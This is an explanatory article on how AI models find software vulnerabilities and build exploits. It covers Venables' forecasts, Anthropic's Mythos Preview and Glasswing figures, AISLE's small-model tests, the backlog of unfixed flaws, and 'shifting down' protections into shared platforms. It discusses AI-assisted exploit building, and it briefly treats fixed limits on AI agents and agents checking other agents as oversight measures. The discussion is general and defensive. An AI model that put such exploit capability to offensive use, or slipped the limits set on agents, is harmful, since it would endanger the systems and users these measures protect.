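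A test can't reveal a flaw in code that it never runs, so more coverage should mean more flaws found, though not necessarily 30% more. If the tests used to reach 40% of the code, a 30% rise takes them to 52%, and the newly tested code may contain many flaws or very few. Venables gave neither the starting coverage nor the number of extra flaws found.

An attacker can run the same kind of search on any program they can get a copy of. What the two sides do afterwards is different:

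- The software's owner confirms that the flaw is real, writes a fix, checks that the fix breaks nothing else and releases it. Everyone who uses the software then has to install it.
- The attacker builds an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in, and tries it on systems that don't have the fix yet.

Releasing the fix can even help the attacker, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. But Bruce Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) that a defender who repairs a flaw denies it to attackers forever.

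### The "tidal wave"

By mid-2026 Venables was describing a "tidal wave of vulnerabilities". He told Curiouser & Curiouser that he was worried about the short term but hopeful about the long run because software owners were using the same models to find and fix flaws in their own code faster than ever.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws that AI could find, and the owner's model finds 90. An attacker with a similar model will find mostly the same ones, so once the owner has fixed them, few are left to exploit. The attacker does much better if they have a stronger model that finds the other ten, or if the owner is slow to fix the 90. The optimistic outcome therefore requires owners to search about as well as attackers and to fix what they find promptly.

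Google and Anthropic make similar forecasts. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expected code to become harder to exploit than ever after a "critical window of risk". Both companies sell AI tools for finding flaws, so their agreement with Venables is not independent support. Schneier, deliberately taking an optimistic view, thought new software would favour the defender but was less sure about old software. Many internet-connected cameras and industrial machines have no security team to update them, and some cannot be updated at all.

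### Fewer flaws per line, many more lines

Venables thought it was not yet clear whether AI would write safer code than people do. When pressed for a prediction, he said that models would ultimately produce fewer vulnerabilities for a given amount of code, but that there would be a "massive amount" of code, giving attackers more to target.

Venables said on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026 that people were talking about a world with at least 1,000 times as much software. A company with a million lines of code and one flaw in every 1,000 lines would have 1,000 flaws. If it then had 1,000 times as much code and a tenth as many flaws per line, it would have 100,000 flaws. To stay at 1,000, it would need to cut the number of flaws per line by 99.9%.

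That total would overstate the danger. Schneier pointed out that people will have AI write much of this software for a single organisation or even a single task. Attackers usually won't have a copy to study, and users will delete some of it within days. But he also wrote that AI-made software was "generally filled with vulnerabilities" in April 2026, so Venables was forecasting a lower rate, not describing the code people were getting then.

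Venables expected the results to vary a lot between organisations. He cited research by Google's DORA team, which studies how companies build software. When companies adopt AI, those with a chaotic development process get "chaos amplified", while those with well-controlled building and testing get "productivity amplified". He said some companies were already using AI agents to clean up their old code, which would also reduce the number of existing flaws.

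People cannot read all this new code. Venables would keep human reviewers for the most critical parts, such as the code that signs a bank's trillion-dollar payments. He would have agents check other agents' work elsewhere, as long as the checkers are independent enough. That independence is hard to achieve if the same model writes and checks the code, because it may miss the same kinds of flaws that it introduces.

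### Was Mythos a turning point?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and restricted it to selected organisations. These organisations would use it through a programme called Project Glasswing to secure important software before attackers had a similar model.

Venables called the "Mythos moment" "a bit of a false moment in time". He said the security community had already spent a year or more watching models find vulnerabilities and chain them together. In spring 2025, though, he had said that attackers' use of AI to do this was overhyped. He added that lower-end models "could and did" find many of the flaws Mythos found, which was one reason he warned against relying on restricted access.

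The best-known test of that claim came within two days of the announcement. Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, which sells AI for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, including two in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD, extracted the faulty code and gave it to small, cheap models.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Spot the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw | 8 of 8 models succeeded |
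| Explain the subtler 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw | 1 of 8 fully, 1 partly |
| Recognise that the repaired FreeBSD code is safe, three times in a row | 1 of 6 models succeeded |

One of the models that spotted the FreeBSD flaw cost 11 cents per million tokens, or pieces of words. But Fort told the models where to look, and sometimes hinted at what to look for. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this its main objection to his tests. Fort himself wrote that the models would do no better than this if they had to search a whole program alone.

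The third row of the table shows why unaided search is much harder. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and ten are faulty. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags half of the sound ones will produce about 5,000 reports, of which only one in 500 will be real. If it wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, about 110 reports will remain, and one in 11 will be real. Somebody has to check every report. Fort noted that large numbers of false reports had ended the programme that paid people to find bugs in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

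AISLE's real searches are better evidence for Venables than these tests. Since mid-2025, the company has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders have confirmed in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Fort drew the same distinction in the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, where he told a critic not to confuse AISLE's "toy experiments" with its record on real software. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), AISLE uses commercial models along with open models (which anyone can download) that it has trained on its own expertise. So a skilled team could find serious flaws without Mythos. Skilled attackers presumably could too, but a small model is a much weaker threat without such a team.

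Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, treats finding flaws and building exploits as separate skills. To measure exploit building, it combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly 3 to 13) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead of it.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos' practical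 advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

Venables was therefore largely right about discovery, but "false moment" understates the jump in building exploits, which is the skill an attacker needs next. Fort's tests also point to this jump. Mythos got its FreeBSD attack to fit by splitting it across 15 messages. None of the small models proposed this, although several suggested other approaches that nobody has tried. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which calls the model a "step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

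His warning about restricted access has held up well. In June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with added safeguards. The NCSC's November findings showed that attackers can also make do with cheap or illegally resold models. Anthropic had never expected the restriction to last. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), predicts that many companies will soon have equally capable models. The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, and its value depends on how much they fixed in that time.

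### The repair bottleneck

The same update reports that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how fast they can verify, report and fix them. Anthropic publishes a running count of vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list. The latest figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

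| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the number still unfixed tripled. Over those five months or so, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23.

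These figures probably make repair look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest reports, and they fix some flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. But Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, of which about 94% were real. It's therefore likely that many thousands more real flaws haven't been reported to any maintainer. Even after a maintainer releases a fix, users may take months to install it.

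Others have presented the numbers more harshly. The security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings about five months into the project, or 0.8%. But only about a tenth of those findings had been reported to maintainers, and the fixes come to about 8% of the flaws reported. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), found it strange that so few flaws had fixes and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Security researchers normally keep details private until users have had time to update, which protects those users but also makes Anthropic's claims hard to check.

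Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of an Anthropic tool fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a publicly available model, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. These results support Venables' optimism about owners who apply AI to their own software, but the maintainers' need for more time is less encouraging for the many companies that build their products on code maintained by a few volunteers.

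### Why one fix can take 18 months

Venables had explained the problem in 2025, before the wave arrived. His former employer needed no new discovery to change the encryption setting, but the change still took 18 months. He gave tl;dr sec a second example, a series of flaws in Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. Some companies that suffered break-ins had known about the flaws and how much they mattered, but installing the fixes changed how their servers behaved, and they were struggling to rewrite their applications to work with them.

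Finding such flaws sooner would have given these companies more warning, but the repairs would still have been slow. Schneier likewise doubted that AI would learn to repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair needs broader testing and a better understanding of the whole system. He thought AI could give defenders the advantage if it also tested each fix on a realistic copy of the customer's systems.

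Venables would measure how much of its software an organisation can reliably rebuild and install from the original code, to find out whether it can make repairs quickly. A team that can do this can make a small change and know that nothing else in the new version is different. Without that assurance, teams are afraid to touch old programs and put off fixes. He preferred this measure to counting vulnerabilities or break-ins, which only shows past results, although he thought companies should count those too.

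He also liked to ask how quickly a company could rebuild all its systems after a disaster. Some had good backups but would need three weeks to restore them because of the amount of data. Others found that their login system could not start without the internal address directory, which itself needed the login system. Working out these dependencies in advance also makes ordinary repairs easier. Venables offered no data on how well either measure predicts break-ins, but the Glasswing figures suggest that he was measuring the right part of the process.

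### Shift down

For years security teams have talked about "shift left", which means dealing with security earlier in a software project. Venables wants them to "shift down" as well, by putting protections into the shared platforms and toolkits that developers use, so that every program built on them inherits the protections.

SQL injection, a common attack, is one example. An attacker types a database command into a website's search box, and a badly written program runs the command instead of searching for the text. If a company has 500 applications that each handle such text in their own way, its developers have to get it right 500 times. If all 500 use a shared toolkit that always treats the text as plain data, engineers can deal with the problem in one place. When they improve the toolkit, the company still has to rebuild and reinstall the applications that use it, so shifting down works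 best where software is easy to rebuild.

By 2026 Venables was applying the same idea to AI agents, including ones that a company buys and cannot rewrite. He told Curiouser & Curiouser that fixed limits on agents should be built into the systems they use, such as a payment system. The limits would then protect the company even if the agent had an undiscovered flaw.

Shifting down has its own risk, because a serious flaw in a shared platform exposes everything built on it. Open-source software has the same problem. Venables estimated that about 80% of its risk comes from 20% or fewer of its packages, and he praised Alpha-Omega, a project that focuses on securing the most widely used ones. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort through bug reports.

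Shared platforms also don't protect software that nobody can move onto them. Ellis (2026) argued in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* that AI was widening the attackers' lead, citing an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. Meanwhile, an attacker with AI can build and test exploits for known flaws against tens of thousands of targets without asking anyone's permission. For old systems that nobody can repair, Schneier suggested using AI to inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the software.
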